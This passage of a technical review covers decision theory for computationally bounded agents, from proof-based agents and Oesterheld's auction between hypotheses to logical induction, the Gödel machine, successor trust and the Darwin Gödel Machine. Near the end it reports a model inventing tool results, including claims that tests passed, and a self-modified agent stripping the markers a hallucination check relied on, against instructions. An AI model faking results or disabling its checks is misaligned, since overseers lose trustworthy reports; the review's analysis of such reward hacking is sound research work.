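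A natural compromise is to intervene on the agent's program instead of its physical action. The diagram would then have one node for the program, with links to everything that runs it. Setting that node to "cooperate" changes both players at once, and the agent gets its payoff of 2. But whoever draws the diagram has to recognise the same program when it is written in another language or made to look different. They also have to decide how to represent an opponent that is only similar, such as one that copies the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for this. Proof search had appealed to them partly because it needs no diagram, since a proof about U covers every copy of A without anyone having to identify the copies first.

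One could also leave the agent less than certain of what it has proved, which can block the proof at the troll's bridge. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls this approach worryingly unprincipled, because bringing an agent's beliefs closer to logic normally helps, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

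## An agent that learns which predictions to trust

The proof-based agents of the previous section have no basis for choosing an action when they can't find a proof. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that can choose without one. Over a long series of decisions, it receives competing recommendations from many small programs, each with a prediction of the reward that will follow. It acts on some of them and learns from the results which programs to trust. This makes it a kind of value-learning agent, but the programs can use any method, including logical deduction.

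### Two bets that defeat a perfect reasoner

Expected-utility theory normally assumes that an agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every mathematical consequence of what it knows. Oesterheld and colleagues use two decisions to show why this assumption causes problems.

In one of them, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. The digit has a definite value, so an omniscient agent takes the digit if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. A real computer probably can't calculate a digit that far out, so it can't use this rule. Nobody knows a quick way to guess such digits better than at random, so it seems sensible to value the digit at 0.5 and take the 0.6. But the standard theory can't explain the 0.5, because nothing about the digit is random.

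The other decision is called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent can take a sure option that pays 0.5, or a contrary option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure option in this very decision and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent is omniscient, so it knows what it will choose, and it always takes the option worth more. If it is going to take the sure option, the contrary option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If it is going to take the contrary option, that option is worth 0, so it takes the sure one. Either way it does the opposite of what it knew it would do, so no such agent can exist. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but games between agents are similar in that each player's payoff depends on what the others expect it to do.

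Slepnev's proof-based agent could handle the contrary option, because it can prove from the offer's code that "if I take the contrary option, I get 0". It would get stuck on the π bet, because it can't prove what the bet pays without, in effect, calculating the digit.

### Estimates, promises and tests

In round t, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a program that also outputs an option, called its recommendation, and a number, called its promise, in every round. The designer decides which hypotheses the agent must consider. Oesterheld and colleagues usually include every program that runs within some time limit.

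The agent has to meet two requirements. "No overestimation" means that its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. As the number of rounds T grows, the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

must fall to zero or below. This is easy to satisfy alone, since an agent could estimate 0 in every round and choose anything it liked.

The other requirement, coverage, concerns hypotheses that predict a higher reward than the agent's own estimate. The agent can ignore a hypothesis that does this only finitely many times. If a hypothesis keeps doing it, the agent needs evidence against it, and can get that evidence only by testing the hypothesis, which means taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the actual reward minus the predicted reward. The agent covers the hypothesis if the agent eventually stops rejecting its higher predictions, or if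 the hypothesis's record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects them. A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the chosen class.

These definitions resolve the adversarial offer when the agent faces it repeatedly. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. Every test yields exactly 0.5, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 in all but finitely many rounds, and because it may not overestimate, it must also receive at least 0.5 on average. The contrary option yields 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. There is no contradiction, because the agent never has to know what the contrary option would have yielded.

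For the π bet, Oesterheld and colleagues have the agent choose in round t between the 2ᵗth binary digit and a known sum x, which can change from round to round. A hypothesis that recommends the sum and promises x always delivers it, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests yield 0.5 on average and the record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, but not for exactly 0.5, because bad luck could push that hypothesis's record arbitrarily low. In the long run, the agent has to earn at least the larger of 0.5 and x on average. It can do that only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sum when x is above it, so it ends up treating the digit like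 a coin toss without having been given a probability.

### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account of play money, its wealth.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its own estimate.
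3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Its new wealth is its old wealth + allowance + reward − bid.
4. Every other hypothesis receives only its allowance, a small payment that shrinks over time.

Suppose two hypotheses compete over the adversarial offer. An optimistic one, with a wealth of 2.0, recommends the contrary option and promises 0.9. An accurate one, with a wealth of 1.0, recommends the sure option and promises 0.5. Leaving out the allowance, the first three rounds are:

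| Round | Optimistic bid | Accurate bid | Option taken | Reward | Winner's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | contrary | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | contrary | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | sure | 0.5 | 1.0 |

From then on, the accurate hypothesis wins every round, paying 0.5 and getting 0.5 back. It needs its own money to do this. If it had only 0.1, it would lose round 3 to the optimistic hypothesis, which would spend its last 0.2 on the winning bid. The accurate hypothesis would then win round 4 with a bid of 0.1, earn 0.5, and be able to bid the full reward it promises in later rounds.

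The allowance gives a hypothesis another chance after early bad luck. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, while the combined allowance per round must shrink to zero. One schedule that meets both conditions gives hypothesis number i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. If the optimistic hypothesis is number 1 and spends its last money in round 100, its allowance adds up to 0.5 by about round 165. It then wins again, loses its money again, and next wins at about rounds 272 and 448. Between round 100 and round one million, it wins about 18 times.

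The auction satisfies both requirements because no hypothesis can go into debt. If bids exceed rewards, the difference must come out of the allowances, so the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. If all hypotheses start with nothing, the schedule above limits the average overestimate to about 0.085 over the first 100 rounds and 0.012 over the first 1,000. Coverage holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid and still loses must have less money than it promised, which means it has lost nearly all of its ever-growing allowance in tests.

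This also deals with the winner's curse, which makes Q-learning's highest estimate too high. A hypothesis with noisy promises tends to win the auction when its promise is too high, but it then loses money because of the error. If this keeps happening, it soon has too little money to bid.

A simpler agent might follow whichever hypothesis has produced the highest average reward in tests, without using promises. Oesterheld and colleagues show how this can fail when the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends the largest number, and a worse one recommends the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. The agent tests the better hypothesis on a choice between 0.3 and 0.4 and the worse one on a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. The better hypothesis gets 0.4 and the worse one gets 0.6, so the agent follows the worse one. With promises, the better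 hypothesis bids 0.9 on the second choice and wins.

The auction adds very little computation, because the agent only has to run the hypotheses and find the highest bid. But the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend something else and promise 1. The agent would then keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

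### What the agent is sure to earn

The argument about the sure option applies to any guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in every round some option pays at least L if the agent takes it, where L may change from round to round. Suppose also that one of the hypotheses can identify this option and calculate L quickly enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of L.

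Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten choice repeatedly, with the payoffs scaled to 0.5 and 1. Taking the 10 always pays 1, so the agent's long-run average must reach 1. An agent that takes the 5 in a fraction f of rounds earns 1 − 0.5f on average, so f must shrink to zero. In the auction, suppose the hypothesis "take the 5" has a wealth of 0.5 and predicts a payoff of 0.5, while "take the 10" has a wealth of 0.6 and predicts a payoff of 1. The second hypothesis wins by bidding its full wealth of 0.6, earns 1, and then has enough to bid 1 in every later round.

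A false claim that the 10 pays nothing does no harm here, because a hypothesis can only recommend an option and promise a reward for it. It cannot bid against an option that another hypothesis recommends, and if it recommends the 10 and promises 0, it loses the auction.

The theorem also covers Newcomb's problem. Taking one box always pays the million, because the predictor foresees it, so the agent learns to take one box. In such cases the agent generally agrees with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what an agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action.

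Similar results hold for options with random payoffs, and for options like the digits of π that only look random to an agent with limited computing power. If a hypothesis can calculate the average payoff of such an option quickly enough, the agent's long-run average reward is at least as high as that average. When all the options are lotteries of this kind, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that their theory is not based on maximising expected utility, though their agent does maximise it where feasible. The agent doesn't need a probability for each outcome, and a bid is just an amount that the hypothesis must pay.

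### Expected utility with logical induction

An alternative is to keep expected utility and drop only the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a prediction market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a statement is true, and the price of a contract serves as the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader in a large class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the price is too low for some kind of statement, a trader that detects the pattern profits by buying, and its purchases push the price up.

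An agent could use these prices to calculate the expected utility of each action, on the condition that it takes the action, and then choose the action with the highest figure. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explains how this can go wrong in a repeated five-and-ten problem:

1. One trader has most of the money. It bets that the agent will get 5 if it takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10.
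2. The other traders are too poor to move the prices, so the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
3. The bet about the 5 was accurate and costs the trader nothing. The bet about the 10 depended on the agent taking the 10. Since it didn't, the market cancels that bet and returns the stake.
4. The trader still has all its money and makes the same bets in the next round.

The false estimate survives because the agent never tries the 10. The market corrects predictions by comparing them with what happened, so it can't correct one about an action the agent didn't take. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld says that you can ignore somebody's forecasts and still check later whether they came true, but if you ignore their advice to exercise more, you never find out whether it was good. His auction avoids the problem because the agent tries an option when a bidder promises a high reward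 for it.

The rich trader is a worst case, and a reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether it represents the real difficulty. The respondent said that logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to look at worst cases. The respondent thought such problems could be expected in real superintelligent agents too, but called this a difficult question. A simple fix for this example is to have the market give probability 1 to everything already proved, so that the agent knows what the 10 pays. But this doesn't help when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to, and those are the decisions for which it needs logical induction.

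Garrabrant considers forced exploration as a more general repair, comparing it to the chicken rule for proof-based agents. The agent takes each action with a small probability ε, regardless of the prices. The rich trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the 10 while exploring, and the agent learns to take the 10 nearly all the time.

However, the agent also takes each bad action with probability ε. If one option in each decision is disastrous and ε is 0.1%, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 decisions.

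Exploration can also lead the agent to a worse choice when somebody predicts what it will do. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes, plus a bonus of up to 100, proportional to how strongly a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows and can't tell when the agent will explore. If the agent usually takes the 5, it gets about 105, and when it takes the 10 while exploring, it gets about 110. It learns that the 10 is worth 5 more and switches. The predictor then learns to expect the 10, and the agent gets only about 10 in most rounds.

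Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when the agent knows something the predictor doesn't. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then takes the 5 or the 10. On tails, it gets an extra 100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on heads. An agent known to take the 5 on heads and the 10 on tails averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5, while one that always takes the 10 averages 10. But an agent that has seen heads gains nothing from taking the 5, and one that has seen tails can no longer affect what it would have done on heads, so it takes the 10 either way. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who avoid revealing whether they know a secret. An agent could avoid the problem by choosing a plan before it sees the coin, but he knew of no way to combine this with logical induction. The auction doesn't remove the obstacle, because on heads a hypothesis that recommends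 the 10 can promise a higher reward than one that recommends the 5, and the agent does receive that reward.

### Why not minimise regret?

Researchers already used regret as the standard measure of how well an agent learns from competing advisers. Regret is the amount by which the best single adviser, in hindsight, would have outperformed the agent over the same rounds. Oesterheld's example in the interview is a chess beginner advised by ten people, one of whom is a grandmaster. A sensible beginner should eventually do at least as well as if they always followed the grandmaster. Some algorithms bring the average regret per round down to zero, even in a hostile environment, provided that they can make random choices the environment can't predict.

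Oesterheld and colleagues object that this criterion can require an agent to earn less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than option 1. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 per round but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 earns only 0.25 but has no regret. A boundedly rational inductive agent that doesn't randomise earns 0.75 whenever it takes option 1, so it learns to take that option.

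They also dislike making a theory of rational choice depend on secret random numbers, although they concede that almost every artificial agent can produce them. This second objection matters less to a designer than the first. Minimising regret remains a reasonable aim when nothing in the environment responds to predictions of what the agent will do, as in most tasks with a fixed set of payoffs.

### Guarantees for the long run only

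The theorems describe averages over an endless series of rounds and don't guarantee how well the agent will do by any particular date. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine the odds at which an agent should bet today on an open mathematical conjecture. Their agent is allowed to make absurd bets on the digits of π at first, as long as it eventually stops.

A hypothesis far down the list may wait a very long time to win. Under the allowance schedule above, a hypothesis that has won nothing takes 51 rounds to save 0.5 if it is third in the list, about 150,000 rounds if it is fifth, and about 3 × 10²¹ rounds if it is tenth. At a billion decisions a second, the tenth would need over 90,000 years. A hypothesis can win sooner if its rivals have little saved. A designer can also choose a more generous schedule, but the agent then spends more rounds on bad hypotheses.

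The agent also never stops making mistakes altogether. It keeps returning to hypotheses that have failed, at longer and longer intervals, in case they were only unlucky. Logical induction can test a new trader with less risk, by giving it so little money that it hardly moves the prices. But this agent can test a hypothesis only by making the whole decision it recommends. As Oesterheld tells Filan, if one hypothesis is a complete disaster, the agent will still make the disastrous decision it recommends every once in a while.

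This rules out the plain auction for tasks with irreversible mistakes. A cleaning robot beside a staircase would eventually have to test the hypothesis that driving over the edge brings a high reward. The criterion also doesn't count the full loss. If the fall wrecks the robot and every later reward is 0, the robot can still satisfy both requirements, because any hypothesis that predicts a reward above 0 will fail its tests. A designer would have to remove such actions from the list of options beforehand.

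The agent is also myopic, meaning it seeks the highest reward in the present round whatever happens later. If a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds, the agent still learns to take it. Oesterheld suggests having the hypotheses bid for the discounted total of future rewards and paying the winner as the rewards come in, though he had not analysed this in detail.

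*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a note based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, credits Oesterheld with solving the problem of untaken actions and explains why plans with several steps are harder. If a rival can outbid a hypothesis halfway through its plan, the plan may fail. Hypotheses could instead buy a whole sequence of actions and the reward at the end of it. The market's rules must then specify whether the owner has to sell to a higher bidder. If it doesn't, a hypothesis that starts out rich can keep control for a long time by buying long plans cheaply.

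Suppose the owner does have to sell, and an action earns 15 if a fair coin tossed the next day lands heads and 5 if it lands tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder pays 10. After heads, a "hyena" bidder offers slightly more than 10, takes over the contract and collects 15. After tails, the hyena offers nothing, and the sensible bidder collects 5. The sensible bidder therefore gets back only about 7.5 on average. Bidding 7.5 doesn't help, because the hyena then only has to offer slightly more than 7.5. Unless several hyenas compete and drive up the price, the sensible bidder can't safely bid more than 5, and the agent may choose another action that is worth less than 10.

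### When two such agents meet

Two boundedly rational inductive agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each seeks only the reward of the current round. With the payoffs used earlier, a player can secure 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than they can secure alone, some pair of these agents will settle arbitrarily close to it. One pair could cooperate almost always and get about 2 each. In another pair, both could cooperate in about 60% of rounds, with one player defecting against a cooperator in the rest, so that the defector averages about 2.4 and the other player about 1.2.

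The proof shows how the agents can reject hypotheses that recommend defecting. In most rounds, both play the agreed mixture and test nothing. In a small share of rounds, one player tests an option and the other plays whatever is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 is therefore tested only against a defecting opponent, so it earns 1 each time and its record worsens. The agent has then met the coverage requirement, even though defecting would have earned 3 in an ordinary round.

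This construction depends on the two agents coordinating their test rounds. The theorem shows that cooperating pairs exist, but it doesn't show that two agents built separately would learn to cooperate. It also gives no reason to expect the equal split rather than the exploitative one. FairBot's cooperation with its copy is more predictable because it follows from the two programs' code, but FairBot has to be able to read that code.

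### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed another standard for agents with limited computing power. They criticised calculative rationality, the property that Wooldridge ascribed to agents that choose by proof. A chess program with this property will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Calculating first how much thinking is worthwhile doesn't solve the problem, because that calculation takes time too.

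Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single actions. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that program l achieves on machine M in a set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program has the highest V of all the programs that M can run. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs is enormous but finite, so at least one of them must do best under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian didn't know which.

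Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for a simpler task, in which a machine reads postcodes on letters and must finish each one before the next arrives. The machine has several neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. Suppose a quick network takes 2 seconds and is right 50% of the time, a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds. The quick network alone sorts 40% of letters correctly, because it finishes in time for 80% of them. The slow one alone sorts 45%. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 52%, because the machine has an early answer and can replace it with a more accurate one if there is time. In their simulation, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7% at six letters a minute, with no extra hardware.

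They expected the strict form of bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there were more programs to choose from, so they also defined a looser form. A program meets the looser form if it would do as well as the best program when given a machine faster by some constant factor. This makes it possible to build programs for unknown deadlines by running a series of procedures, each with about twice as much time as the one before.

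The adversarial offer poses no paradox for a designer choosing between programs. A program that takes the sure option earns 0.5 and one that takes the contrary option earns 0, so the designer installs the first. A bounded-optimal program is also the best choice from its first decision onwards, while a boundedly rational inductive agent may behave badly for a very long time. But the auction gives a general method for building an agent, and nobody has a general method for finding the bounded-optimal program in a complicated world. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes, for example if an adversary predicts which program the designer will install.

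## Programs that rewrite themselves on proof or on test results

Russell and Subramanian's designer compares whole programs and installs the best one. A program can also do this job itself by changing its own code. This is risky because a bad change may damage the part of the program needed to detect and reverse it. The program could require a proof that a change is an improvement, or it could test the changed version.

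### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, worked out the version that demands proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One part acts in the world and can be any ordinary method, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs in a theory with six groups of axioms:

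- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- how much reward each input brings, and what each computation and action costs
- what the designer knows about the environment
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory
- what the memory contained at the start, including the program itself
- the utility to maximise, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life

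The machine can also add parts of its memory, such as recent sensor inputs, to a proof as facts, so its proofs can draw on experience.

The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program, called switchprog, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The statement it has to prove is the target theorem:

u(s with switchbit = 1) > u(s with switchbit = 0)

Here, s is the machine's state at a specified time, u is the expected utility from then on, and switchbit is a single bit that decides whether switchprog runs. The left side is the utility of rewriting now. The right side is the utility of keeping the current program, which would go on searching for other rewrites. Switchprog may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function, but a new utility function must be an improvement as measured by the old one.

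Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 per hour. A rewrite would take 10 hours and raise its earnings to 1.2 per hour, for a total of 990 × 1.2 = 1,188. That is more than the 1,000 it would earn unchanged, but the rewrite would also delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise spend 100 hours finding another 10-hour rewrite that raises earnings to 1.5 per hour, waiting would yield 100 + 890 × 1.5 = 1,435. The target theorem for the early rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

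Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this example. If the axioms are consistent, he argues, running an accepted switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. Strictly, the axioms must also be true, because a consistent theory can still prove false statements about the world. The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever accept a rewrite, or that the new program will be the best one possible.

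The Gödel machine combines the two approaches. Like a logic-based agent, it relies on proof, and it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. Until it finds such a proof, a Q-learner may choose its actions.

An agent that uses proofs to compare its present course with an alternative also risks the spurious proofs described earlier. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, shows that an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem in this way if its fallback is to take the 10 unless it can prove that another action yields more. The Gödel machine's fallback is its present program. The machine seems to escape this simple form of the problem because its target theorem refers to the state that results from setting one bit to 0, whatever the bit's real value, instead of using the condition "if I don't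 switch". Setting the bit this way resembles a causal intervention.

### Why nobody has built one

One obstacle is the time it takes to find a proof. The searcher runs every proof-writing program in turn and gives shorter programs more time. In phase i, a program with probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a ten-instruction program has a probability of 1 in 16¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹². Even if that program needs only 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search takes on the order of 10¹⁵ steps, or about two weeks at a billion steps a second. For a 20-instruction program that also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes tens of billions of years.

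Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in order because it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program. In this example the constant is 10¹² or 10²⁴. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one finds a proof that justifies the switch. Schmidhuber left open which useful theorems a designer should supply at the start to shorten the search.

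The proof may also not exist. Any consistent theory that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when there is no proof that a change is useful. But people adopt many changes without proof, by trying them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example of a change that seems to need a trial. A new testing tool might help or hinder a program that writes code, depending on the task and on how the program's language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to prove which will happen.

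*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as "elusive" until capable language-model agents arrived. But the systems built on those agents dropped the proof requirement, so there is still no full implementation.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that would remain even if finding proofs were easy. They considered an agent that takes an action only if its theory, T, proves that the action achieves a goal. The agent may build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Someone who trusts T can see that the successor is as safe as the original agent. But the agent itself can't prove this:

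1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will take an action b only if T proves that b achieves the goal.
2. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one. If it could work them all out in advance, the successor would hardly be more capable than the agent. It needs an argument that covers every b.
3. That argument needs the principle "if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal".
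4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a given b only if it already proves that b achieves the goal.
5. The agent can therefore vouch only for those actions that it has already checked, and it can't approve the successor in general.

This also matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later rewrites, since they affect the utility of the present one. Any proof the machine finds does cover them, but this requirement makes proofs harder to find. He suggests, for instance, that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine seems to need the principle in step 3 to prove this in general.

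Giving the agent a stronger theory than its successor avoids the problem, but only for a finite number of rewrites. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom for T₁, and so on. An agent with T₁₀ can approve a successor with T₉, which can approve one with T₈. After ten generations the successor has only T, and the chain ends. Starting at an infinitely high level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of such levels is finite. Each generation can also prove less than the one before.

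Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to avoid this decline. One uses an endless series of theories, all at least as strong as T, in which each theory trusts the next. Without a restriction, the first theory could translate its own proofs into the second and prove that it can trust itself, which would make it inconsistent. They therefore let theory number n trust the next one only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. The first theory can check this for any given n but can't prove it for all n at once, which blocks the translation. However, the first theory also proves that some number does encode such a proof, so an agent using it would be certain that standard set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

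The other way adds an unknown whole number, k, to the theory. If k is above zero and the theory proves a statement, the agent may conclude that the statement holds with k − 1 in place of k. Each generation lowers k by one, but no agent in the chain knows its value, so none of them can prove that the chain will end. The theory is consistent for any value of k. It isn't clear, though, what k would stand for in a real agent.

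Agents that accept probable conclusions instead of requiring proof may not face the obstacle. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed this in 2013 but did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

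The idea of testing a program's changes to itself is older than the Gödel machine. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a "success-story algorithm", which let a program change how it learned and later undid any change that had not been followed by faster reward. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar principle to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, running and editing code. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes an agent's tools and instructions but not the language model.

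The DGM keeps an archive of versions. At the start the archive contains one agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new version.
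4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best versions go on to a total of 200.
5. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

where c is the number of working children the version already has. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick it. As in Q-learning, some exploration prevents the search from settling too early on the option that currently looks best.

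Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests decide whether the agent has solved them. Polyglot has shorter tasks in several programming languages. They also ran restricted versions of the search:

| Search | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
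| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best version so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. An early one replaced the clumsy editor with a tool that finds and replaces text. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The archive mattered because changes often failed. Only 51% of new versions could still edit code. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents but led to better versions later. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, but only after proving that a larger gain would follow.

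### How far to trust the scores

The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked, a human-designed system that scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck may therefore explain part of the differences on SWE-bench.

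Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The 38.0% on Polyglot comes from the 50 tasks that the DGM used to compare versions. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, while the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as on the 50 tasks. The agent's score is still more than double the starting agent's, but the gain shrinks from 24 points to 16.5.

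The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. On SWE-bench, where the DGM had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the final agent 59.5% when both were switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot, where the DGM had tested versions with OpenAI's o3-mini, the starting agent scored 35.6% and the final agent 36.8% after the same switch. Some of the changes may only have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

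Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked, but it has turned out to be faulty. OpenAI audited the selection in February 2026, as The Decoder and Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) report. Of the 138 audited tasks, which models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the selection's tasks in training. This exposure can't easily explain the DGM's gain, because the starting agent used the same model. But faulty tests could have led the DGM to discard good versions or favour ones whose solutions happened to suit the tests.

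In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 rounds to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool results. When the model had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote out a tool's results without having used the tool, including reports that all tests had passed. The software recorded special markers whenever a tool ran, and a check counted a result as invented if the markers appeared in the model's own text. Version 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent, but it did so by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing. Version 96 reached 1.67 legitimately, for example by deleting invented results from the output.

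This is reward hacking by changing code. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and found more gaming when the functions were visible. They discovered the trick by reading the code, which the archive keeps for every version. Another precaution is to make the final test harder to reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) mentions a system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

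### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM assumes that a version which solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement is a coding task here, but it is not always true. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a version's worth from the results of its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this estimate combines the performance of the version's entire clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

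Suppose version A scores 50% and its three descendants score 44%, 46% and 45%, while version B scores 40% and its descendants score 51%, 55% and 50%. A is the better parent by its own score, but A and its descendants average about 46% and B and its descendants average 49%, so the clade average favours B. The program rates a version by what it leads to, as TD-Gammon rates a backgammon position by the expected result of the game.

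Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true worth of each clade could do everything a Gödel machine does. A real program has to estimate that worth from the few descendants it has built and tested, and a new version has none. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a 2026 method by Lai and colleagues that gives each clade a probability distribution instead of a single figure. The method draws a number at random from each distribution and picks the clade with the highest number, so a clade with few results still has a chance of being picked.

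The DGM can't change its own rules for keeping versions and choosing parents, but a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

Reported scores have risen with each system. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists scores on 60 SWE-bench tasks of 56.7% for Wang and colleagues' method and 78.3% for the coding agents in a successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). But the systems used different language models, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better search and how much from better models.

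### Untested cases and false axioms

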